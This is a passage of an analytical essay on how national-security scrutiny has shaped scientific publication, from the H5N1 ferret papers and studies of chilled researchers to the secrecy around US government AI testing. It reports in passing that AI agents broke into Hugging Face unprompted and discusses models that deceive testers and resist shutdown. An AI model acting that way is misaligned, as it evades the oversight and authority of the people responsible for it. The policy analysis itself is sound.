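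Everyone was free to discuss the dispute. Some scientists argued that the experiments should never have been done, while others attacked the redactions as censorship. Kawaoka wrote in *Nature* in January 2012 that his virus did not kill ferrets. Members of the board explained their reasoning in the same journal on 2 February, according to The Hindu's *Lab-created H5N1 viruses removed natural barriers* (2012). Flu researchers also agreed to pause this kind of experiment for two months. The pause lasted about a year, until January 2013, as Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* notes.

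The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers, new data and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread between ferrets through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance, and that other countries might cooperate less if the United States appeared to be hiding useful health information.

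The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research, because his altered viruses appeared as lethal as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance was poor at catching a new strain before it spread, and a list of laboratory mutations might distract from the ones that mattered in nature. The board published these arguments alongside the majority's. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed full publication, also complained in a letter that reached the press that officials had arranged the March meeting to favour publication.

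### The Dutch export licence

The American advice was voluntary, but Fouchier also faced a binding restriction at home. The Dutch government held that sending his manuscript to *Science* in Washington was an export of controlled technology under European Union rules, so he needed a licence. Fouchier objected that he was doing basic research, which the rules exempted. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

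Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence for his paper. In 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government, reading the exemption for basic research narrowly and finding that Fouchier's work had a practical aim. In 2015 an appeal court set that judgment aside because the centre already had its licence and so had nothing to gain from the case. It did not decide whether such papers need a licence. A Dutch virologist in Fouchier's position would therefore still have had no more legal certainty than Hellman had in 1977. An American would have more legal protection because the US exempts manuscripts sent to foreign editors.

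Withholding the details burdened the experiments' defenders more than their critics. A critic could argue that making the virus was reckless without knowing a single mutation, but Fouchier and Kawaoka needed their data to show that the work was useful and less dangerous than it sounded. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka believed the board changed its mind partly because his team explained how few mutations a circulating virus would need. He could make that argument to the board in private months before he could publish the evidence.

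### American pathogen policy in 2026

In March 2012 the NSABB complained that officials should deal with dangerous research before anyone has written a paper. American policy has since moved in that direction and now focuses on whether an experiment should happen at all. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research on a biological agent falls under that term if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment.

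Research that could lead to such an outcome may receive money only after a review body has checked that it falls outside the ban. The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves such a country or another entity of concern, though the White House will monitor research that combines biology and AI.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised this kind of research, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If he is right, a federally funded American team could not now do the experiments that led to the 2012 dispute, so there would be no manuscript to argue about. Privately funded work remains legal for now, but an institution that takes no federal funds may lose eligibility for them if it does such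 work without equivalent oversight.

The policy puts little direct pressure on publication. Journals "could consider" reviewing relevant papers more strictly, and a funded researcher may have to warn a publisher before submitting. The definition of serious harm to society is more worrying for authors, because it can include an "information hazard", roughly, knowledge that is itself dangerous. A reviewer could therefore recommend against funding an experiment because of what it would reveal, and officials could then prevent the research instead of restricting its publication.

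The penalties could make researchers very cautious. Someone who fails to recognise and report banned work may lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years, and the government may treat her violation as her employer's. A university that stops a harmless study faces no comparable penalty. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive".

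The details depend on guidance from the funding agencies, which the policy gives 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials planned to implement the policy in mid-November. A suspension of potentially dangerous projects, ordered in May 2025, stays in force until the guidance and the review body exist.

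Both sides have kept speaking publicly. Wain-Hobson had been publishing weekly essays against risky virology since January 2024. Within days of the policy's release, the American Society for Microbiology objected that stopping some of this research would weaken the country's defences against outbreaks (ASM, 2026). But a scientific society can object more easily than a virologist waiting for a grant, so its statement doesn't show that individual researchers feel equally free to do so.

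This history suggests that treating research as a national-security matter doesn't always work against people who want it to stop. Critics of gain-of-function research argued for years that it could cause a pandemic, and in 2026 the government adopted much of their position in the name of national security. But many American officials think they need to have advanced AI before China does, which they did not think about transmissible bird flu. People who call for a halt to AI development are therefore asking officials to give up much more, as those who called for renouncing the hydrogen bomb did.

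### What kept the restrictions narrow

| Restriction | What it covered | Who reviewed it | Time limit | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davida's secrecy order, 1978 | One invention | Government officials | None stated | None |
| Voluntary cryptography review, 1981 | Research areas chosen by the NSA after consulting technical societies | The NSA, then a mixed panel of five | "Promptly" | To the author, where feasible |
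| H5N1 redactions, 2011–12 | Certain details in two papers | Outside advisory board | None | Published, with the dissent |
| Pathogen policy, 2026 | Seven broad kinds of outcome | One body of officials and experts | 90 days where practicable | Annual public report, without sensitive information |

Even a precisely defined restriction could be harsh. Davida's order covered a single invention, but he could not find out what was wrong with it, and the order was lifted only after public protest. Publishing the reasons for a restriction seems to have helped more. Once the NSABB explained that it feared a virus both lethal and transmissible, Kawaoka and Fouchier knew what to address and returned with relevant data. Independent reviewers also helped, because the board's members could change their minds without admitting that a government department had been wrong.

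Deadlines were the weakest feature in practice. Neither the secrecy orders nor the H5N1 advice had one, and the flu researchers' pause, planned for two months, lasted about a year. The 2026 policy is better on paper, since it sets a 90-day target for reviews and promises to name the reviewers. But it identifies the material it covers less clearly, because its seven outcomes could describe a great deal of ordinary microbiology. Public reporting has also been limited. *High Risk Research*, published in January 2026 by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, urged the health department to publish more about how it assesses the risks of such research.

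The right to refuse may have mattered more than any of these features. Cryptographers could ignore the NSA's comments, and *Science* and *Nature* could have printed the flu papers against the board's advice. Reviewers who can only persuade have to limit their requests and explain them well. A virologist who needs federal money has no right to refuse under the 2026 policy, and neither does a contractor with a clearance who wants to publish an AI test result.

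These disputes are all on record because someone objected publicly. Davida had his university's support, and two governments wanted to discuss Fouchier's paper. A student who dropped a thesis topic after hearing about Meyer's letter would have left no record, and the count of 46 papers includes only those whose authors sent them to the NSA. If five more authors had abandoned papers because they expected trouble, the share of papers affected would have been 7 in 51, or about 14%, rather than the official 2 in 46, or about 4%.

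## Surveys and natural experiments on scientists under security scrutiny

Nobody recorded the papers that cryptographers and virologists decided not to write, but social scientists have looked for such decisions indirectly. Some ask scientists, in confidence, what they changed because of scrutiny. Others compare the later work of scientists who came under scrutiny with that of similar scientists who did not. Most of this evidence concerns health researchers and scientists with ties to China, so applying it to AI safety requires some extrapolation.

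### The list of health grants

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of which funded studies of sexual behaviour. The proposal failed by two votes. That October, Republicans in Congress asked the NIH's director to justify ten grants, and a committee staffer then sent the NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and none lost funding.

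Two to three years later, the sociologist Kempner asked the scientists how the dispute had changed their work (*The Chilling Effect*, 2008). Kempner interviewed 30 of them and sent a survey to all 162 people named in the controversy, of whom 82 replied. Of those who replied, 51% said they now removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from grant applications. One scientist had started to call sex workers "women at risk". Some also changed their research, with 17% dropping studies or choosing not to renew them and 7% redesigning studies to seem less controversial. Four people changed careers, including one who moved abroad and one who left academic research.

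For many of them, this caution was a way to keep working. More than half thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only a third thought their own chances had fallen, and all but eight had already applied to the NIH again. Some were proud to be on the list and became more determined to finish their research. Even these scientists, who would count in the self-censorship model as placing a high value on speaking, censored themselves.

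Nearly half the scientists did not reply. Even if none of those 80 people changed anything, about 42 of the 162 (26%) removed words and about 20 (12%) dropped or redesigned a study. Those shares are still large, given that nobody lost a grant because of the list. The people who didn't reply may also have been more frightened than those who did. Three scientists refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data. Kempner warns that she cannot prove the dispute caused the changes, because she relied on people's memories and had no comparison group of scientists who studied similar topics but were not on the list.

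Kempner measured words and topics, not opinions, but the choice of topics affects what people can later argue. Scientists avoided topics including condom use, abortion and harm reduction, which means making risky behaviour less dangerous without requiring people to stop. One scientist added abstinence to a study despite believing that research had shown it did not work. If such changes were common, supporters of condom programmes would later have less new evidence than supporters of abstinence, which would put one viewpoint at a disadvantage even if nobody had hidden an opinion.

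### Fear of investigation

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage, and ended it in early 2022. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that it mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin, often because they had failed to disclose relationships with Chinese institutions. The initiative openly investigated about 150 academics and criminally charged about two dozen. The best known was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The authorities arrested him in January 2021 and dropped all charges a year later, after his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed.

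The NIH ran its own investigations from 2018, mainly into undisclosed foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that the known cases involved at least 214 scientists by July 2021, and that 90% of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs. *Pandora's Box*, a journal column, reports that a later NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

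People disagree about whether the China Initiative was worth this. Thorp (2022), who edits the *Science* journals, argued in *The China Initiative must end* that it had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets passing prematurely to China. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) documents the harm that US-China tensions did to science, but also notes that many American policies responded to real corporate espionage and to China's practice of forcing foreign companies to hand over technology.

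Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 42% were afraid to conduct research, 65% worried about collaborating with China, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% had considered avoiding them. The most common reason, cited by 84% of the people avoiding grants, was fear of legal liability for mistakes on forms. Even people with nothing to hide can have this fear, since anyone can make such a mistake.

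Xie and colleagues' report that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers is somewhat misleading, because their appendix shows that this figure combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure. The response rate is also unknown. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's case, distributed the survey through its members and through professional associations. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people who felt harmed were probably more likely to answer, which would exaggerate the results. A smaller survey at five universities, which had a 32% response rate, found that 28% had considered avoiding federal grants, compared with 34% of the full sample in the larger survey.

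One item came close to measuring fear of speaking. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 31% gave as a reason for feeling unsafe that others might report what they said or did. The main text describes this as reporting to the American or Chinese government, but the appendix mentions only the Chinese government. In the five-university survey, only 8% gave nearly the same reason. The two surveys had fairly similar results on grants but very different results on speech, and some of the fear about speech was fear of the Chinese government.

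Scientists who think about leaving also don't necessarily leave. Xie and colleagues counted scientists of Chinese origin who had started publishing in the United States and later moved to Chinese institutions. Their yearly figures add up to 1,062 people in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021, a rise of 40%. However, the number had risen by 49% in the three years before the China Initiative. The absolute increase was larger after 2018, but these figures don't clearly show that the Initiative drove people out.

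### Changes in output, funding and topics

Publication records show what scientists did, regardless of what they told a surveyor. The usual method, *difference-in-differences*, takes the change in an exposed group and subtracts the change in a similar, less exposed one, as in the earlier invented example of two groups of 100 researchers.

Jia and colleagues compared life scientists in the United States who had written papers with colleagues in China to those whose foreign co-authors came only from other countries. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison across science and engineering in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*. Flynn and colleagues looked at ethnicity, which they inferred from names. In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared researchers in China who had American co-authors to those who had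 European ones.

| Study | Sample | Main estimates for the exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 scientists with Chinese co-authors and 78,086 without | Publications down 2%, citations down 10% |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 scientists with Chinese co-authors and 13,685 without | Federal funding down 17.5%; more changes of topic |
| Flynn and colleagues | Online CVs and publication records | Students 15% less likely to enter US doctoral programmes; US-based researchers 8–11% less productive |
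| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with American or European co-authors, but not both | Citations down 6%, papers in top journals down about 9% |

The investigations themselves can explain only a small part of the 10% drop in citations among scientists with Chinese co-authors. The 214 known NIH cases equal 0.6% of those scientists in Jia and colleagues' sample. Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than scientists elsewhere. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some felt they had to choose between American research money and Chinese colleagues, because any mistake in reporting a collaboration might bring intense scrutiny. It is unclear whether citations fell because the papers got worse or because other scientists avoided citing them.

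It is harder to establish that government scrutiny caused the decline. The pandemic disrupted work with China from 2020, although Jia and colleagues found that the decline began in 2019. Flynn and colleagues date many of the effects they found to around 2016, before the China Initiative existed. These effects also reached ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and people with no professional ties to China. Applications and enrolments from Chinese graduate students fell more in Republican-leaning states. Earlier research had found no rise in visa refusals that would explain the drop in enrolment.

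Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility, more than formal policy, made people withdraw. If so, ending a government programme might not bring them back. Their estimates are less settled than the others because their paper has not been peer reviewed and its figures have changed. Fortune (2024) reported a productivity loss of up to 6% from an earlier version, and the May 2025 revision raised the estimate to 8–11%.

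Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether scientists changed research topics. They measured how much the mix of journals each scientist cited differed between her new and earlier papers, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). If a scientist's references went from 80 in physics journals and 20 in engineering journals to 20 and 80, she would score about 0.53. In 2019, scientists with Chinese co-authors began to shift more than the comparison group, even before they received any new grant, so new grants alone don't explain the shift.

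Changing topic helped some people keep their funding, but it gave no clear protection to early-career scientists or scientists of Asian descent. In the fields that lost the most scientists, such as nanotechnology and particle physics, those who changed topic lost even more funding.

This measure does not capture what the papers argued. A researcher who switched from supporting cooperation with China to opposing it would score 0 if she cited the same journals. She might also score high without changing her opinions, just because she had lost the co-author who suggested half the references.

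Flynn and colleagues found that researchers in the United States overall cited work from China about as often as before, but ethnically Chinese researchers there cited it less. This result bears more directly on expression than their others. Some of these researchers may have wanted to hide a connection to China, though others may have lost touch with colleagues whose work they used to read.

For AI safety, the clearest implication is for the view that the United States and China should cooperate. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, published by the Australian defence think tank ASPI, reports that collaboration between the two countries in critical technologies peaked in 2019, although the United States remains China's largest research partner. Scientists who work with Chinese colleagues can say from experience whether joint research is useful and what it risks giving away. If they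 withdraw, supporters of cooperation lose some of their most credible witnesses, and sceptics lose some too, because a failed collaboration can convince a scientist that cooperation is a bad idea.

### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

The China studies cannot isolate the effect of secrecy, because the scientists faced investigations, lost funding and public hostility at the same time. The economist Daniel Gross studied a case that better isolates it. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered the applicants for roughly 11,000 patents to keep their inventions secret, especially in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. Gross found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view but also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it.

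Officials did not choose these inventions at random, which makes comparisons with other patents difficult. A world war also differs a great deal from the present. Still, the mechanism would apply to AI. If an agency classified a new method for detecting deception in models, other researchers could not improve on it, whatever their views on slowing AI development. This would disadvantage some views more than others only if those views depended more on the classified methods.

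### What security professionals say in confidence

If people who work in national security all dismissed the risk of losing control of AI, an AI researcher who depended on them would have reason to keep quiet about it. A survey from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, suggests that many take the risk seriously. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, collected confidential answers from 111 security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most (87%) worked for the US government or had done so. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. (The think tank's press release wrongly says that 33% of respondents expected this to happen.)

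The respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates running from 15% to 75%. Misuse by adversaries was still the most common worry, and 72% placed it among their top three threats, compared with 39% for people gradually handing over decisions to AI. This fits the idea that misuse suits the language of security best, but the survey's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the security community ignores loss of control. The survey closed before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the disclosure cannot have influenced the answers.

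The respondents leaned towards caution when weighing speed against safety. Of those who gave both an estimate of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. One respondent expected safety to "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

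These 111 people may not be typical of the profession. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people worried about AI were probably more willing to answer over 70 questions about it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, funded the survey. A larger sample does not correct for who chooses to answer, although the report's foreword says the sample size was meant to prevent too much bias in either direction.

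The press release also claims that strong agreement on mandatory regulation in the anonymous answers has not led to broad public calls for it. This gap could be a sign of self-censorship. However, the press release's figure, 93% in favour of mandatory rules on AI's cybersecurity risks, comes from only the 42 cybersecurity experts among the respondents. Nobody counted how many of them had publicly supported such rules. Serving officials also have ordinary reasons not to campaign for new laws, and some experts may never have been asked by a journalist.

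### Measuring withheld opinions

None of these surveys asked AI researchers whether they had withheld a safety view because of a clearance, an export rule or attention from Congress. Psychologists have studied self-censorship in their own field. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* reports on a survey of 470 professors about ten contested conclusions, including claims about the reasons for women's underrepresentation in science. More conservative professors censored themselves more on all ten, though the correlations were modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.35.

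The same design would work for AI safety. Surveyors could ask researchers how far they agree with each of the five safety views and how reluctant they are to express that opinion publicly. If people who favour slowing development were more reluctant than equally convinced people who worry about misuse, that would be much better evidence of a viewpoint effect than a fall in publications would be.

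Self-censorship among AI safety researchers would not show that the government was responsible, since psychologists have censored themselves without any security agency investigating them. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a review of research on academic censorship, reports that many academics say they would discriminate against conservatives in hiring, promotion, grants and publication. An AI researcher who keeps quiet about wanting a pause may likewise fear the colleagues who will review her next paper. A useful survey would therefore have to include a question about whom researchers fear, and repeat it after the security rules change.

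## The record of government AI testing bodies

No one has yet surveyed AI researchers both before and after a change in the security rules. The American and British testing bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, provide another kind of evidence, because their governments issued documents when they changed what the bodies should study. Both bodies lost the word "safety" from their names in 2025, but they have since behaved differently enough from each other that Britain is a useful, if rough, comparison for the American case.

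### The new names and the dropped words

The British government was the first to rename its institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, also said the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with ruling out a topic.

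In the United States, official language about AI safety changed before the testing unit's name did. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the unit, had sent a new agreement to its outside scientific partners. The old agreement listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of them. In the new one, NIST dropped all three terms, asked partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", and no longer encouraged them to look for models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. A researcher at one partner organisation criticised the change to *Wired* but asked to stay anonymous for fear of reprisal.

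The instruction covered only joint work with the government, so a partner could still publish a paper on AI fairness under her own name. But it comes closer to openly favouring an opinion than anything later in CAISI's record. NIST replaced "AI fairness" with "ideological bias", a rival description of what is wrong with how models treat people, and the change had nothing to do with protecting secrets.

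Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the name CAISI that June. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Yet most of the tasks he gave the unit were about security, including testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and looking for hidden backdoors in foreign systems.

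By March 2026, a NIST (2026) presentation listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list did not include discrimination or loss of control.

Under its mission statement, CAISI is also supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That wording suits misuse better than loss of control, since nobody can demonstrate what a future system will do. The wording is less of an obstacle now than in 2025, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

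That page's long title comes from another change of vocabulary. In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI. BusinessToday's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's statement that official language should reflect the technology's "limitless opportunities". The order defines superintelligence as whatever federal law already calls AI. People who worry about loss of control normally use "superintelligence" for a future system that surpasses humans at everything, so an official who wants to warn about such a system no longer has a separate word for it.

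### How Executive Order 14409 works

The classified cyber benchmark and voluntary reviews described earlier come from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Much of the order is about protecting government computers, but Section 3 sets up the process for testing AI models before release.

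The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop the benchmark and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials. The order names several of them by office, but not the head of NIST, who oversees CAISI. NIST has only a consulting role in the wider process.

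A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners, whom the developer and the government choose together, may receive the model well before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Nondisclosure requirements on the government's access protect the company's secrets but also limit what testers can say afterwards.

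Finally, the agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not specify when sharing is appropriate, and it neither requires nor forbids telling the public.

The threshold depends only on cyber ability. A model that is excellent at hacking could therefore become a covered model even if it does exactly what its developer intends, while a mediocre one that deceives its testers and resists shutdown could not. Someone who fears loss of control would be more worried about the second model. The threshold would also exclude a model that can help design a biological virus but is bad at breaking into computers.

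The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of an apparent shift from safety, such as making AI follow human values, to security, such as protecting AI from attackers. The shift isn't complete, because three days after the order Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, directing security agencies to make sure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The government evidently cares about controlling the AI it uses, but it has not asked the NSA to measure how controllable other people's AI is.

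### The halt to publication

A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations. According to the summary of the report in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while agencies implemented the order, and CAISI would continue testing models internally. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

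Rivalry between agencies may also explain the halt. The *Journal* described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. An agency that loses such a contest may lose its right to publish even if nobody objects to its findings.

The halt deprived the public of less information than it might seem, at least about American models. In 2024, CAISI, then under its old name, and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST still lists such pre-deployment testing among its older news. The evaluations it lists under the CAISI name before June 2026 cover Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek. CAISI also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lagged behind the leading American models.

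CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, so it must have kept most of its results private before anyone ordered it to. Its original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to match Lutnick's directives and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

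CAISI also lacked leaders who could have fought for it. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and removed him four days later. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks.

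In November the post was still vacant, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) that CAISI's staff had recently been reporting informally to a White House office. They asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for people who still worked there. Some critics fear that the White House could now alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

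### The secret framework

The White House finished the voluntary testing framework by the start of August. Semafor reported that it discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place.

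In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process had been "productive". Outsiders learned about the review from the company under review, and could not find out which standards Astra had to meet or what "productive" meant. If the reviewers had serious doubts, the nondisclosure terms could have stopped them from saying so, while Altman was free to describe the process as he chose.

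Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over government power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get it. In September the White House science office sent the group 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. The AI critic Gary Marcus published some of them, but could report little beyond the names of two officials involved in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The lawsuit was still going on.

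In November Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, complained to the Associated Press that officials were still not publicly explaining such decisions. The framework was therefore probably still secret at the start of December 2026, though this inference relies on reports a few weeks old.

### Objections from Congress and civil society

On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He also supported the NSA's new role and wanted the two agencies to work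 together.

Budd told Cairncross and Kratsios that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments. The text is less clear. It lets the director decide which models are covered, but says only that the agencies running the benchmark share assessments as appropriate. If Budd is wrong, the Treasury or CISA could argue for releasing a result that the NSA would prefer to withhold.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. In the letter, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports, removed its directors and taken down documents about its testing agreements. His main complaint was that CAISI, according to press reports he cited, had stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models repeat the Communist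 Party's talking points. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study this and publish the results "as appropriate".

In their letters, Khanna and Budd both defend publication mainly as a way to compete with China. Neither asks what CAISI has learned about discrimination or the risk of losing control of an American model. Khanna was writing for a committee on China, so his focus on competition is unsurprising. Budd had no such reason, but an appeal to competition was more likely to persuade the officials he was writing to. Lawmakers can object to secrecy and still leave out safety views that don't suit a security audience.

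The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote to the White House asking for the framework. Tim Harper, who works at the center, argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law, an objection that would apply whatever the tests showed.

### Would publishing help attackers?

The Semafor column that defended keeping offensive cyber knowledge private also argues there is little to hide yet. It accepts that nobody would tolerate secret tests for new drugs or cars, but says that the government knows less about AI safety than the companies do, and that the real purpose of the testing process is to give the government a head start on what is coming.

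Testing bodies have good reason to keep their test questions secret. The questions might contain attack methods, and once a test circulates, developers may train their models on it, deliberately or not, which makes the scores much less informative. The case for withholding other details is weaker, because an attacker learns hardly anything from the names of the models tested, the kinds of risk examined or the number of days a review took.

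Test results can give attackers some help, and how much depends on the model. Most criminals could use a leading American model only through the company's service, with its safeguards in place. A finding about a Chinese model that anyone can download would help them more, because they could run the model on their own computers and remove the safeguards. CAISI went on to publish findings of that kind in July.

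### What CAISI has published since June

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July and appeared on NIST's website on 17 July, five weeks after the *Journal* reported the halt. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable *open-weight* model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it was released. Its general abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier.

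CAISI and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before the model's developer, Moonshot, planned to release its weights. They gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

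They also set the models 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker chooses on the target computer. The best American models achieved this in 20 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The written findings don't name those American models, and they show how capable American models had become only as a standard that Kimi K3 didn't meet.

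The two bodies reported that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting attacks. They had tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability, so readers did not learn whether the American safeguards would have worked.

| Published in 2026 | By | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | CAISI | Capabilities and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model |
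| 23 July, updated 12 August | CAISI and UK AISI | Cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model |
| 28 October | Scale AI, in partnership with CAISI | Chemistry benchmark, with results for about 30 models |
| Autumn | CAISI | Practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI |
| 24 November | CAISI | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps its users |

The chemistry benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions about work that could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, ran it on about 30 leading models, which answered about half of the questions correctly. The best got about 67%. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dangerous, it usually answered anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This finding is unflattering to the industry, and it came out under a government partnership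 after the halt. But the government had chosen chemistry as the subject, and a private company announced the results.

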